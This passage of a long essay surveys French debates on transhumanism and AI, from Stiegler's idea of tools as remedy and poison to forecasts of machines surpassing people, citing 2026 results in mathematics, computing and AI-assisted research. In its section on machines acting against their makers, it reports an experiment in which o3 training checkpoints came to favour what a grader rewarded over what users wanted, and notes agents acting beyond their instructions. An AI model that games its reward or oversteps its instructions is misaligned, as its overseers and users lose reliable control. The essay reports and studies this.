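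This argument is weaker than Ganascia's. A machine that matched people at everything would not be a god, since people are not gods. Mensch's two-year warning also suggests that he expected a great deal from such machines. Hogg points out that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain why he played down the risks. Although he and Altman were selling much the same product, Altman could gain from saying that AI was dangerous and Mensch from saying that it was not.

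## How Bernard Stiegler's arguments entered the debate

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was more interested in how tools had already affected people than in what machines might become. He ran a bar in the 1970s, and when it failed he robbed banks. His lawyer wanted him to plead a political motive, but Stiegler says in Ballast's interview *Bernard Stiegler : « Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée »* (2019) that he simply needed the money. He studied philosophy in prison, later directed the music research institute IRCAM in Paris, and in 2005 co-founded Ars Industrialis, a political and cultural group concerned with technology.

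Two of Stiegler's ideas matter for transhumanism. One is that human beings have always formed themselves through external tools. The other is that every tool is a *pharmakon*, Greek for both remedy and poison, because it can heal or harm depending on how people use it. Other writers, more than Stiegler himself, applied these ideas to transhumanism.

### No human before the tool

Stiegler published the first volume of *La Technique et le temps* ("Technics and Time") in 1994. In it, he argues that people can inherit experiences they never had through the objects others made. Animals inherit the genes of their species, but most of what one animal learns dies with it. A person who studies a chipped flint, however, can learn how to strike the stone and then find a better way, without ever having met its maker.

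Stiegler concludes that humans developed together with their tools, rather than becoming fully human first and then picking them up. He argues that this includes planning and remembering, which seem to happen inside the mind but developed with the objects people used for them. Archaeology gives this some support, since in 2015 researchers reported stone tools from Kenya about 3.3 million years old, older than any known fossil of the genus *Homo*. But his argument needs a sharper contrast between humans and other animals than there is, because chimpanzees also learn techniques from one another.

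In *Des «fins de l'homme» à l'«invention de l'homme»* (2016), Anne Alombert, a philosopher who later worked with Stiegler, applies his arguments to transhumanism. She suggests that there may never have been a "human" who existed first and then acquired an artificial memory or prostheses. She thinks augmenting individuals matters less than whether societies can adopt the digital surroundings they already live in.

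### Writing as remedy and poison

Stiegler's standard example of a pharmakon is writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers it to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for memory. Alombert's *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* compares this offer to the promises of transhumanists. A written text can hold more than a mind and survives its author, so it offers augmentation and a kind of immortality. Thamus answers that people who rely on texts will stop exercising their memories and will repeat things they have not understood.

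Theuth and Thamus were both right about writing. Very few people can now recite a long epic, but mathematics and law could not have developed as they did without writing, and Thamus's warning survives only because Plato wrote it down. According to Stiegler, Plato's Socrates wanted people to know what writing could do to them, but never wanted them to reject it.

Stiegler calls knowing use "adoption" and passive use "adaptation". He explained the difference in June 2020, six weeks before he died (Heidenreich and Weber-Stein 2024, *Bernard Stiegler*). Someone experienced can take morphine for a short time at the right dose, whereas someone inexperienced may just adapt to it and become addicted. With writing, schools taught people to interpret texts and argue with them. When the Ballast interviewer objected that handing minor tasks to machines frees the mind for better things, Stiegler replied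 that this would be true if new institutions taught people how to live with the machines, but that without them the pharmakon necessarily poisons.

He also held that no pharmakon is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb, because everything depends on the situation. His interviewers asked whether heroin was not simply more dangerous than caffeine. He replied that circumstances matter there too, and that bebop would probably not have existed without heroin. The interviewers' objection was stronger than his reply. A doctor can do much more good with morphine than with nerve gas, mostly because the substances themselves differ. Anyone deciding which technologies to allow needs to know about such differences in advance.

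### Against both camps

If people have always been technical, Fukuyama has no untouched human nature to protect, and enhancement is not the great novelty transhumanists announce. The 2022 article *Pour une éco-critique de l’Entropocène* makes the same point about ecology. It presents Stiegler's diagnosis as no longer opposing technical humanity to an original nature, and it links the loss of species to the loss of knowledge and cultures.

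But many transhumanists would readily accept that people have always been technical. Yann Minh had already made the point with his man with a hammer, and *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle* (Kyrou, 2018) reports that Elon Musk said in 2016 that people were already cyborgs because of their phones and computers. Minh and Musk take this as a reason to go further. Stiegler would object that each new tool also takes something away. Alombert writes that there is no pure "augmentation", since every augmentation brings a diminution.

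This is too strong as a universal rule, because it is hard to name anything important that people lose by wearing glasses. It is more plausible for tools that do part of a person's thinking. Stiegler complained that satellite navigation had turned taxi drivers into automata. In 2020 the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that drivers who had used it more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. They retested only thirteen of the fifty drivers three years after the first test, but among those thirteen, heavier use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory.

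Stiegler's own theory also limits the claim that enhancement is nothing new. Alombert stresses that technical organs can be detached from the body. A person can put down a hammer, lend it or redesign it, but cannot do the same with an edited gene. Editing an embryo returns technique to biological inheritance, which tools had allowed people to go beyond. In addition, no one can knowingly adopt their own genes before birth. Stiegler's distinction thus leads to something close to Habermas's objection to choosing a child's traits, without appealing to nature.

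For adults, what matters is who designs the tools and whether the people who live with them can understand and change them. Alexandre and Ferry cited artificial retinas and asked who would refuse to see. On Stiegler's view, one should also ask who will be able to repair the retina if its maker stops supporting it, as Second Sight did with the implants in its patients' eyes.

### Few direct replies

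Stiegler and his colleagues seem to have had few direct exchanges with Alexandre, Ferry or Ganascia. Alombert's 2016 article appeared in French in an Italian philosophy journal, the same year as Ferry's *La Révolution transhumaniste*. It discusses Kurzweil and the plan to open a Paris branch of Singularity University, the Californian school he co-founded, but it does not discuss Alexandre, Ferry or Ganascia. Alombert compares Kurzweil, nicknamed the pope of transhumanism, with Pope Francis, who had just published an encyclical on the environment. It struck her that people were being promised immortality when they could not look after their planet.

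Stiegler's own book of that year, *Dans la disruption*, was about how quickly digital firms overturn institutions. On 18 January 2017, the month Alexandre and Ganascia spoke at the parliamentary hearing, Stiegler told his seminar that disruption was the extreme stage of rationalisation and a limit beyond which lay the unknown. This closely resembles the usual definition of the singularity, although he was describing a social crisis, not the arrival of a superior machine.

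Stiegler also shared Kurzweil's belief in acceleration. In the Ballast interview he lists how long successive technical systems lasted: a million years for the first chipped stones, then 300,000, 100,000 and 30,000, then 3,000 years for Egypt, 300 for Rome and 70 for the steam engine. He says nothing is stable today. The figures are very rough, and Ganascia's warning about extending a trend indefinitely would apply to them. Stiegler does not mention transhumanism in that interview, although he discusses automation at length.

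Stiegler addressed posthumanism in China in "On Automatisms and Posthumanism", one of the *Nanjing Lectures* (Stiegler, 2020) he gave between 2016 and 2019. He was blunter in the June 2020 interview, where he called transhumanism the most developed discourse of Silicon Valley's libertarianism and said that transhumanists intend to replace mankind with stronger machines. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein asked whether this was a real danger, since it sounded like science fiction. "What is dangerous is the mindset," he answered, meaning the belief that calculation can solve everything. A medical question, he said, needs a doctor's judgement, whereas Alexandre expected algorithms to take over the doctor's decisions.

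This was a poor description of transhumanists. Technoprog wants people to live longer, and Kurzweil expects them to merge with machines. Stiegler also traced the mindset to the economist Friedrich Hayek, saying that Hayek believed everything is calculable. Hayek had argued nearly the opposite. In 1945 he wrote that no planner could gather and process what millions of people separately know, and he defended markets for that reason.

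Ariel Kyrou, a journalist and essayist who had published a book of conversations with Stiegler in 2015, wrote the clearest direct reply to one of the French disputants, Ganascia. Kyrou accepts Ganascia's distinction between technical and moral autonomy but disputes his view of science fiction. Ganascia had complained that scientists now took their justifications from fiction, whereas writers had once taken their ideas from science. Kyrou answers that ideas have always passed in both directions, and that problems begin when people confuse science with fiction.

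Kyrou's best example is Vinge. In a 1986 novel, Vinge's characters give rival explanations for the disappearance of humanity, including ecological collapse, an attack from space and ascent to a higher state. Kyrou thinks the novel makes readers reflect, while Vinge's 1993 essay presents one such story as scientific truth. This is slightly unfair, because Vinge also considers in the essay that the singularity may never happen. Kyrou concludes that science fiction is much like a pharmakon, poisoning people who drift along with the dominant illusions and helping those who can use it as therapy. He doesn't mention Stiegler here, but the idea is recognisably Stiegler's.

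Other writers applied Stiegler's ideas later or reached similar conclusions independently. Mróz, in *A Stieglerianesque Critique of Transhumanism*, applies Stiegler's concepts to Zoltan Istvan, an American transhumanist who ran for president in 2016, and objects that Istvan never explained how he would implement a general right to health care. Herbrechter (2025), in *Vers la deconstruction du transhumanisme*, offers a parallel criticism based on "critical posthumanism", a European current with feminist, decolonial and ecological roots. He wants to take apart humanism without attacking human beings, and he treats transhumanism, populism and neoliberal capitalism as connected dangers.

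### Alombert and Longo on generative AI

Alombert contributed to *Bifurquer* (2020), a book that Stiegler wrote with a collective in the last year of his life. She has since taught his work at the University of Paris 8. Her February 2025 article takes the example of writing and extends it to ChatGPT. Writing let people store memories outside themselves, she argues, but a chatbot also takes over the work of expression. To write a letter, a person has to imagine a reader and draw on memories that nobody else quite shares. People who leave this to a machine may lose the ability to do it.

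She adds that language models predict the most probable words on the basis of past texts, and so systematically eliminate anything singular or new. Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician who also contributed to *Bifurquer*, explains that after "Marie's favourite dish is", a model rates "pizza" above "wood". Developers add some randomness to the choice of words so that the same question does not always get the same answer. In *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, he compares the result to a hurricane, whose shape is always new and hard to predict but which nobody would call creative. He thinks a jazz singer who varies a familiar tune in front of an audience is inventing, partly because the singer takes a risk.

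Longo also claims that every new mathematical proof requires new concepts, and that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive something impossible from it. But in 2026 AI systems solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and computers have checked many of the proofs. Either the systems found new concepts or, contrary to Longo's claim, new proofs don't always require them.

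Alombert's inference has a similar flaw. The most probable answer to a new question may be one that nobody has written before. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, which need not be typical ones.

Her worry about uniformity is better founded. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers ideas from a language model for very short stories. Readers rated these stories as better on average than those written without help, but the stories also resembled one another more, which makes the help a fairly exact example of a remedy that is also a poison. Alombert also predicts that models will learn from text written by other models and so become more repetitive. Experiments published in *Nature* in 2024 found that when this happens over several generations of models, rare cases disappear first. Later work found that keeping the original human texts in the training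 data largely prevents the damage.

Both writers connect the technology to an ideology. Longo argues that belief in an imminent singularity makes studying seem useless, and that the myth of replacement helps employers hold down wages. He doesn't name Alexandre, whose *Ne faites plus d'études* came out in 2025. His criticism only partly fits Alexandre, who wants young people to keep learning, but faster and outside the universities. Longo wrote his essay for *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a collection of twenty texts that Alombert edited with Alban Leveau-Vallier and Baptiste Loreaux. The notice *Au-delà des mythes de l'IA* describes the book as opposed to both naive fascination and simplistic rejection, which is the position Stiegler had taken on technology in general.

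Alombert gives two examples of what adoption might look like. On Wikipedia, people write articles, argue about them under public rules and correct them. Tournesol, a platform run by an association of the same name, recommends videos that its users judge reliable and important, rather than those that keep people watching. Stiegler had tried something similar in the suburbs north of Paris, where his group used a free version of the video game Minecraft to involve residents in planning their towns.

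These alternatives are real but fragile, as Wikipedia shows. Language models are trained on its articles, and people now use them to answer questions they used to look up there. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, and named AI-generated answers as one of the causes. The decline in visitors will probably reduce the number of volunteers.

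### Whether the forecast matters

Stiegler's followers agree with Ganascia on a good deal. Like him, they deny that machines have wills of their own, and they want people to watch the machines' owners instead. Alombert quotes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who said in 1980 that talk of artificial brains helped to hide decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

Ganascia and Stiegler differ over what a tool is. In Ganascia's example of a self-driving car, the passenger chooses the destination, but Stiegler would say that tools also shape what people want. He recalled a 1979 concert in Paris at which the pianist Arturo Benedetti Michelangeli sat in silence for two minutes, announced that his piano was cold and walked out. Journalists called him a diva, but Stiegler thought that after so many years the piano had become part of the pianist. Likewise, a phone that suggests where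 to go is part of how its owner decides. Stiegler therefore considers complete autonomy an illusion and hopes only that people can choose some of the things they depend on.

Besnier wants to defend language and shared meaning against machines that simplify them. Stiegler thinks it is too late for that, because writing is itself a technology and has already altered the minds of those who read. Since he cannot defend language against technology, Stiegler can only defend one way of using symbols against another.

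Stiegler's approach barely addresses whether machines will in fact overtake people, which is a serious gap. At the end of her 2016 article, Alombert places climate scientists' warnings beside Singularity University's announcement of a superior artificial intelligence, and suggests that both may conceal the same inability to imagine a future. But the climate forecasts rest on well-tested physics and a century of measurements, and anyone deciding what to do needs to know which prediction is better supported. Stiegler was also careless with the forecasts he did use. He told Ballast that an MIT study had found 47 per cent of American jobs open to automation. The figure comes from two researchers at Oxford and estimates what was technically possible, not what would happen.

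In *Bernard Stiegler : lost in disruption ?* (2017), Alexandre Moatti, who also traced French transhumanism back to the 1930s, counted more than thirty books by Stiegler since 1994, or about one every nine months. He argued that Stiegler's recent public statements were closer to ideology than to rational thought, and objected especially to the jargon, which he thought served as passwords for followers. Moore, in *Crediting Stiegler*, looks for a more sympathetic reading but acknowledges the charge that Stiegler attacked capitalism's pursuit of certainty while being dogmatically certain of his own arguments.

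Most of what Stiegler recommends would be worth doing whether or not the singularity comes. Parents, for example, already have to decide how much time their children spend on phones, and they would decide better if they knew how apps hold a child's attention. In answer to Alexandre's urgency, Stiegler's view, as he told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, is that adoption takes time and speed pushes people towards adaptation. If he is right, telling the French that they have no time to deliberate makes the technology more likely to harm them, even if the predicted date is wrong.

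But people can adopt a tool only if someone understands it. They learned to live with writing because teachers could master it and pass it on. If machines came to surpass people in most kinds of thinking, even experts might be unable to follow what the machines were doing, and no school could teach it. Stiegler's remedy therefore depends, more than he admitted, on whether the forecast that machines will surpass people is right.

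## Can machines overtake people?

Alexandre and Ganascia seem furthest apart on whether machines will surpass people. They were arguing about four independent claims: that machines may do most intellectual tasks better than people, produce new ideas, speed up their own development, and act against their makers' wishes. Alexandre has asserted or assumed all four at one time or another. Ganascia firmly denied only the last, and he was more guarded about the rest than his reputation suggests.

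The question of whether machines will be more intelligent than people is hard to settle because, as Andler and Khamassi (2025) point out in *IA, quo vadis ?*, people have examples of intelligence but no agreed definition of it. They also distinguish two aims AI researchers have had since the 1950s. One was a synthetic intelligence, which would be the same thing as human intelligence but with a different origin, just as synthetic vanillin is the same molecule as the vanillin in a vanilla pod. The other was a substitute that does the same jobs in whatever way works, as chicory takes the place of coffee. Ganascia's objection that machines have no consciousness counts against synthetic intelligence, but Alexandre's forecasts about radiologists and programmers could come true with only a substitute.

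Alexandre made the dispute harder to settle by putting it in terms of IQ. According to the podcast description *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, he told a dinner debate on 28 January 2025 that within a decade human intelligence would amount to a thousandth of AI's. The description also mentions a gain of one IQ point every four and a half days, or about 81 points a year. But an IQ score only ranks a person among other people. Fewer than one person in ten billion would score 200, so a score of 800 has no clear meaning. The scale also has no true zero, so nobody can be a thousand times more intelligent than anyone else on it. Ganascia had already called the idea of a machine's IQ absurd at a bioethics hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* (2018). He was answering "a certain doctor", very probably Alexandre.

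### Ordinary intellectual work

Ganascia never denied that machines could outdo people at particular tasks. He wrote in The UNESCO Courier in 2018 that computers could help to analyse and reconstruct most dimensions of intelligence, "except perhaps humour". Other specialists were more doubtful in the hearings that de Ganay and Gillot held for parliament in 2016 and 2017. Jean-Claude Heudin, who ran a college of digital media, ranked machine intelligence on six levels. He put AlphaGo on the third, for machines better than most people at one task. He said that a machine better than every human at one task was already utopian. He thought that a machine better than people at most tasks was a very long way off, and that the highest level, an "ultimate" AI, would never arrive.

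Four months later AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, of the research institute Inria, had pointed to a different weakness. He said AlphaGo could not have played draughts against a child unless engineers completely reprogrammed it. That was true of the systems of 2016, but a single language model can now write software, translate a contract and prove a theorem.

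The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how far such general systems have come. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

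The best machine still loses to professionals in their own trades more often than it wins. But an architect could not also do the video editing and the data analysis, and one person attempting every project in the index would probably fail at nearly all of them. Alexandre's forecast that AI will surpass nearly all human beings in 2027 is already close to right if he is comparing AI with one person at a time, across work done at a computer. The summary published with the interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, omits the word "nearly", which makes the forecast much bolder, because AI would then also have to surpass the best specialist in every field.

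The index covers only freelance projects that people can do at a computer, so success on them does not disprove what Jean-Christophe Baillie, a robotics entrepreneur, told the 2017 hearing. He said that the office cleaners he met each morning did work of staggering complexity, which robots could not manage at all.

Machines also still fail at things that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general. But small failure rates add up in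 long jobs. If a job has twenty steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete only about 54 per cent of such jobs.

Visual errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. Oudeyer had described the same weakness in 2016. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of a truck, too few for a person to notice, could make a program classify it as something else with 99 per cent confidence.

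Alexandre's most precise forecast about AI concerned programming. On 9 November 2016 he told the rapporteurs that mediocre human coders would be unable to compete with AI after 2025, and that within fifteen years AI would write code better and faster than an average programmer. He was right, and his fifteen-year estimate was probably too cautious. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes that figure from a securities filing, which adds that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. An AI company adopts its own tools sooner than a bank or a ministry would, but Alexandre's forecast was about AI's ability rather than its adoption.

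He forecast that AI would overtake the best radiologists before 2030. L'Obs gave the deadline as ten years from early 2017. Neither date has passed yet. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists helped by AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers than radiologists working without it, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. This is good evidence for the technology, but it shows AI assisting radiologists, as Ganascia expected.

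Machines now outperform most people at a large and growing share of intellectual tasks, but they do not yet outperform professionals at most professional work. Alexandre judged the speed of progress more accurately than Heudin did. This progress does not refute Ganascia's position, because his argument did not depend on how well machines perform tasks.

### Candles and light bulbs

At the 2018 hearing on bioethics, the rapporteur Jean-Louis Touraine cited the familiar claim that a computer that studied candles would design better and better candles but never invent the electric light bulb. He asked Ganascia whether AI would ever be capable of such leaps. Ganascia replied that machines worked within a given framework and used only the descriptions that people had supplied. He thought it very improbable at that time that a machine could change those descriptions for itself. He added that he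 could not say what would happen in the future, and that researchers had worked on the problem since the beginning of the field.

This was a cautious forecast, but its account of the technology was doubtful. A deep network that learns to recognise faces receives raw pixels and labels supplied by people. It learns which edges, shapes and combinations of shapes to use without people specifying them.

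A problem called 3-SAT has since provided a good test of Touraine's example. The task is to determine whether any set of answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers, or about 10³⁰. Over several decades researchers found methods that needed only around 1.31¹⁰⁰ steps, a few hundred billion. In Touraine's terms these were still better candles, because each extra variable multiplied the work by a fixed factor. Most specialists believed that no method could avoid that kind of growth, a belief known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

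In October 2026, AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes OpenAI's result, which came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal model had found the central algorithm without human input. This looks much more like inventing the light bulb than improving the candle.

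It was one of several successes. On 6 October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reports that three of them contained a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released proofs about the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in their signs, but there is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table, and mathematicians had suspected since the 1970s that there was none for the permanent. Scott Aaronson reports that the AI-written proofs confirm this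 (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade, which suggests that machines were not merely good at searching for counterexamples.

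Some of the new results are still incremental improvements. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches found elliptic curves (a kind of cubic equation) with a richer supply of rational solutions than any known before, raising the record rank, the usual measure of that supply, from 29 to 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

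Ganascia could better defend his position by pointing to the choice of problems. Andler and Khamassi argue that a general intelligence would have to identify new problems as well as solve existing ones, and would need to set its own goals to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model behind the 722 manuscripts was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. People had chosen the problems, and the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. A proof in pure mathematics also requires no experiment, whereas Gérard Sabah, the retired CNRS researcher, told the 2017 hearing that strong AI would need to form theories, test them by experiment and want to do something.

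But most human mathematicians also spend their careers on problems that someone else posed, and they still have ideas. The claim that machines will produce new ideas is true, at least in mathematics and computer science. Alexandre made this point in the interview about 2027, citing researchers who had said that AI would never solve high-level problems and then saw it surpass them. Ganascia had partly agreed in 2024, when he told Visionary Marketing that machines create in Alan Turing's sense, by producing something that surprises people. His examples went back to a piece of computer-composed music from 1957. He still denied that such machines have a will.

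### More chips, not only smaller transistors

Ganascia's objection to extending Moore's law concerned how many transistors engineers can fit on a chip. The computing power available for AI also depends on how many chips companies buy. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, gives only 1.4-fold a year. The remaining factor of almost 1.8 comes mainly from buying more chips, making them bigger and designing them better for AI. The capacity of all the chips sold to date to run AI agents has grown even faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI (November 2026) in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*.

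The physical limits of transistors are therefore of little use in predicting what AI will do in the next few years. Ganascia was right that transistors cannot keep shrinking forever, but progress in AI did not depend on further shrinking.

These figures do not prove Kurzweil right either, since his law concerns how much computing a fixed sum buys. Companies can expand their computing faster than that law predicts only by spending more. If computing per dollar improved at the pace of Moore's law, sustaining 2.5-fold annual growth for ten years would require annual spending to rise about 300-fold, which no industry could afford. The growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Ganascia's warning about extending a curve applies to these investments as it did to transistors, and to any expectation that the present pace will last until 2045.

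### Machines that improve machines

Ganascia answered in 2024 that a machine that reprograms itself is only doing machine learning. This applies to a program that adjusts its own settings, but not to AI systems that do the research used to build the next system. Alexandre clearly means these systems when he says that AI must not improve itself without supervision. By late 2026 AI systems had begun to do such research, and the laboratories disagreed about how much difference it made.

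*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

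Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to extra computing power and organisational investment. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) quotes DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

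The two companies' figures are easier to reconcile than their statements. If AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would still take 54 per cent as long as before, so it would go less than twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. OpenAI's figure covers only short tasks that someone had decided to give to an agent, so the real gain was probably smaller, and a laboratory could easily miss it in a noisy index.

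METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found stronger evidence of acceleration in OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Something besides the number of chips improved, but the curve does not show what, since a good idea from a human researcher would have had the same effect. The data also come only from one company's models predicting that company's own code.

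The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040, still five years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

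AI contributes to its own development, a possibility Ganascia did not allow for in his 2024 answer. But I. J. Good's argument depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner, which nobody has yet shown. The METR figures make such acceleration more plausible than it was a year earlier, while DeepMind's steady index is the best evidence against it.

### Acting against their makers

In 2017 Alexandre told the hearing that there would be no "Terminator" scenario before 2035, a view he took from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's best-known AI researcher. Two months earlier he had said that deep learning would eventually produce a strong, self-aware AI able to replace people. According to Picard's review *La Guerre des Intelligences*, Alexandre's 2017 book describes an AI with consciousness and free will, and in it he reminds readers that *Homo sapiens* eliminated the Neanderthals. Henri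 Verdier, the civil servant in charge of the state's digital services, gave the most direct warning in the parliamentary record when he said in November 2016 that a few safeguards would not stop an AI from escaping human control.

Ganascia answered all such fears by distinguishing technical from moral autonomy and arguing that machines cannot choose their own ends. In 2024 he said that people need not worry about a machine having a will opposed to their own.

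Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The researchers asked whether a model trained this way learns to do what its users want or what the grader rewards. The two usually coincide, which makes it hard to tell. So the researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that the grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

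The versions had no safety training, and the researchers had created the conflict artificially, so the experiment does not show how often a released model would behave like this. It does show that ordinary training can unintentionally make a model prioritize its score over the people it works for. AI agents have also acted beyond their instructions outside such experiments, as Reuters noted in December 2026, citing a Bloomberg report on Anthropic and OpenAI.

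All of this is consistent with Ganascia's view that machines lack moral autonomy. The model did not deliberate about what was worth wanting. Its preference for the grader came from training that people had designed, a material chain of cause and effect like those he described. He could even say that people had assigned the grader as an objective and that the machine remained faithful to it.

But that reply removes the reassurance he drew from the distinction, because the model, like the boat-racing program, would be pursuing an objective that was not quite what people wanted. Ganascia seems partly aware of the difficulty, since he also said in 2024 that machines must always submit to human will and control, which he would not need to insist on if they could not do otherwise.

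Machines therefore already act against their makers' wishes in a limited sense, without any consciousness or rebellion. Whether such behaviour could ever threaten humanity depends on how capable the systems become and how well people can correct them, and the o3 experiment measured neither.

### Still short of a singularity

Ganascia's central prediction in *Le mythe de la Singularité* was that there would be no singularity, and so far there has not been one. Machines have not replaced or enslaved people, and researchers can still make forecasts about the next few years, even if they disagree. This is weak confirmation because the date he was disputing is 2045. Even if that date passed without a singularity, one could still come later. Ganascia likes to recall that the economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when in fact it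 took thirty-nine.

Even a machine that outperformed every professional would amount to a singularity only if it made change too fast to foresee. Computers have beaten every human chess player for about twenty years, and people still play chess. Automating research, by contrast, could affect everything that depends on it, but laboratory work, manufacturing and regulatory approval would still take time.

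The AI results of 2026 have no bearing on whether anyone could copy a mind into a computer. An AI system can prove a theorem without resembling a human brain, so its success does not show that a brain scan could preserve a person's memories. Progress toward copying a mind depends on neuroscience. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not record how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as a person learns.

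## Can the change be refused or regulated?

In a debate for the magazine *La Vie* in June 2018, Alexandre said that science creates as many problems as it solves, but he did not think anyone could stop it. Several of his opponents thought people could simply say no. They never formed a united group. Some were Catholics, others mocked Catholics, and the most radical attacked the remedies the rest proposed.

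### Saying no

Pièces et main d'œuvre, which wrote the hostile reports on TransVision and the mock trial, works in Grenoble, a city with many public laboratories and chip makers. The group describes itself in *Call from the Chimps of the Future* as a workshop for building a critical mind. The title refers to Kevin Warwick, who said that people who refused enhancement would be the chimpanzees of the future.

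In its 2015 essay *Transhumanisme : du progrès de l'inhumanité*, the group asks who pays for this supposedly unstoppable progress. Politicians put tax money into Grenoble's nanotechnology and brain-implant laboratories because they hope for growth. Corinne Narassiguin, a spokeswoman for the governing Socialist Party, wrote in 2014 that if a technological advance is possible, someone will carry it out whether or not societies are ready. The group saw this as politicians preparing the public for something they were funding themselves. This argument is strong where research depends on public money, but weaker against Google. In *France Inter soutient les inhumains* (2017), the group also accused public radio of teaching listeners that technological progress was invincible.

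Pièces et main d'œuvre gives two main reasons for refusing. The first is that an enhanced person would depend on the firms that design and sell the parts. The second is that ageing and death come to everyone without anyone intending them, which makes people equal and unites them as one species. The second reason is shaky. Rich Frenchmen already live much longer than poor ones, and in the same essay the group blames pesticides for a rise in Parkinson's disease, so some of that suffering would come from human decisions. Alim-Louis Benabid, a Grenoble surgeon, calmed Parkinson's tremors with electrodes in the brain. The group says he should have fought the pesticides instead, but banning them would not help people who already have the tremor.

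The group does not predict that refusal will succeed. In *Transhumanisme et cannibalisme*, it concedes that transhumanism follows the strongest tendency of industrial society, and says that people can oppose it only by going against that tendency.

Jacques Testart helped to produce the first French baby conceived by *in vitro* fertilisation, born in 1982. In 1986 he announced that he would give up research that could lead to choosing embryos by their genes. Others carried on, and British doctors reported the first pregnancies from genetically tested embryos in 1990. His refusal alone did not stop the technique, which may be why he now wants legally binding rules.

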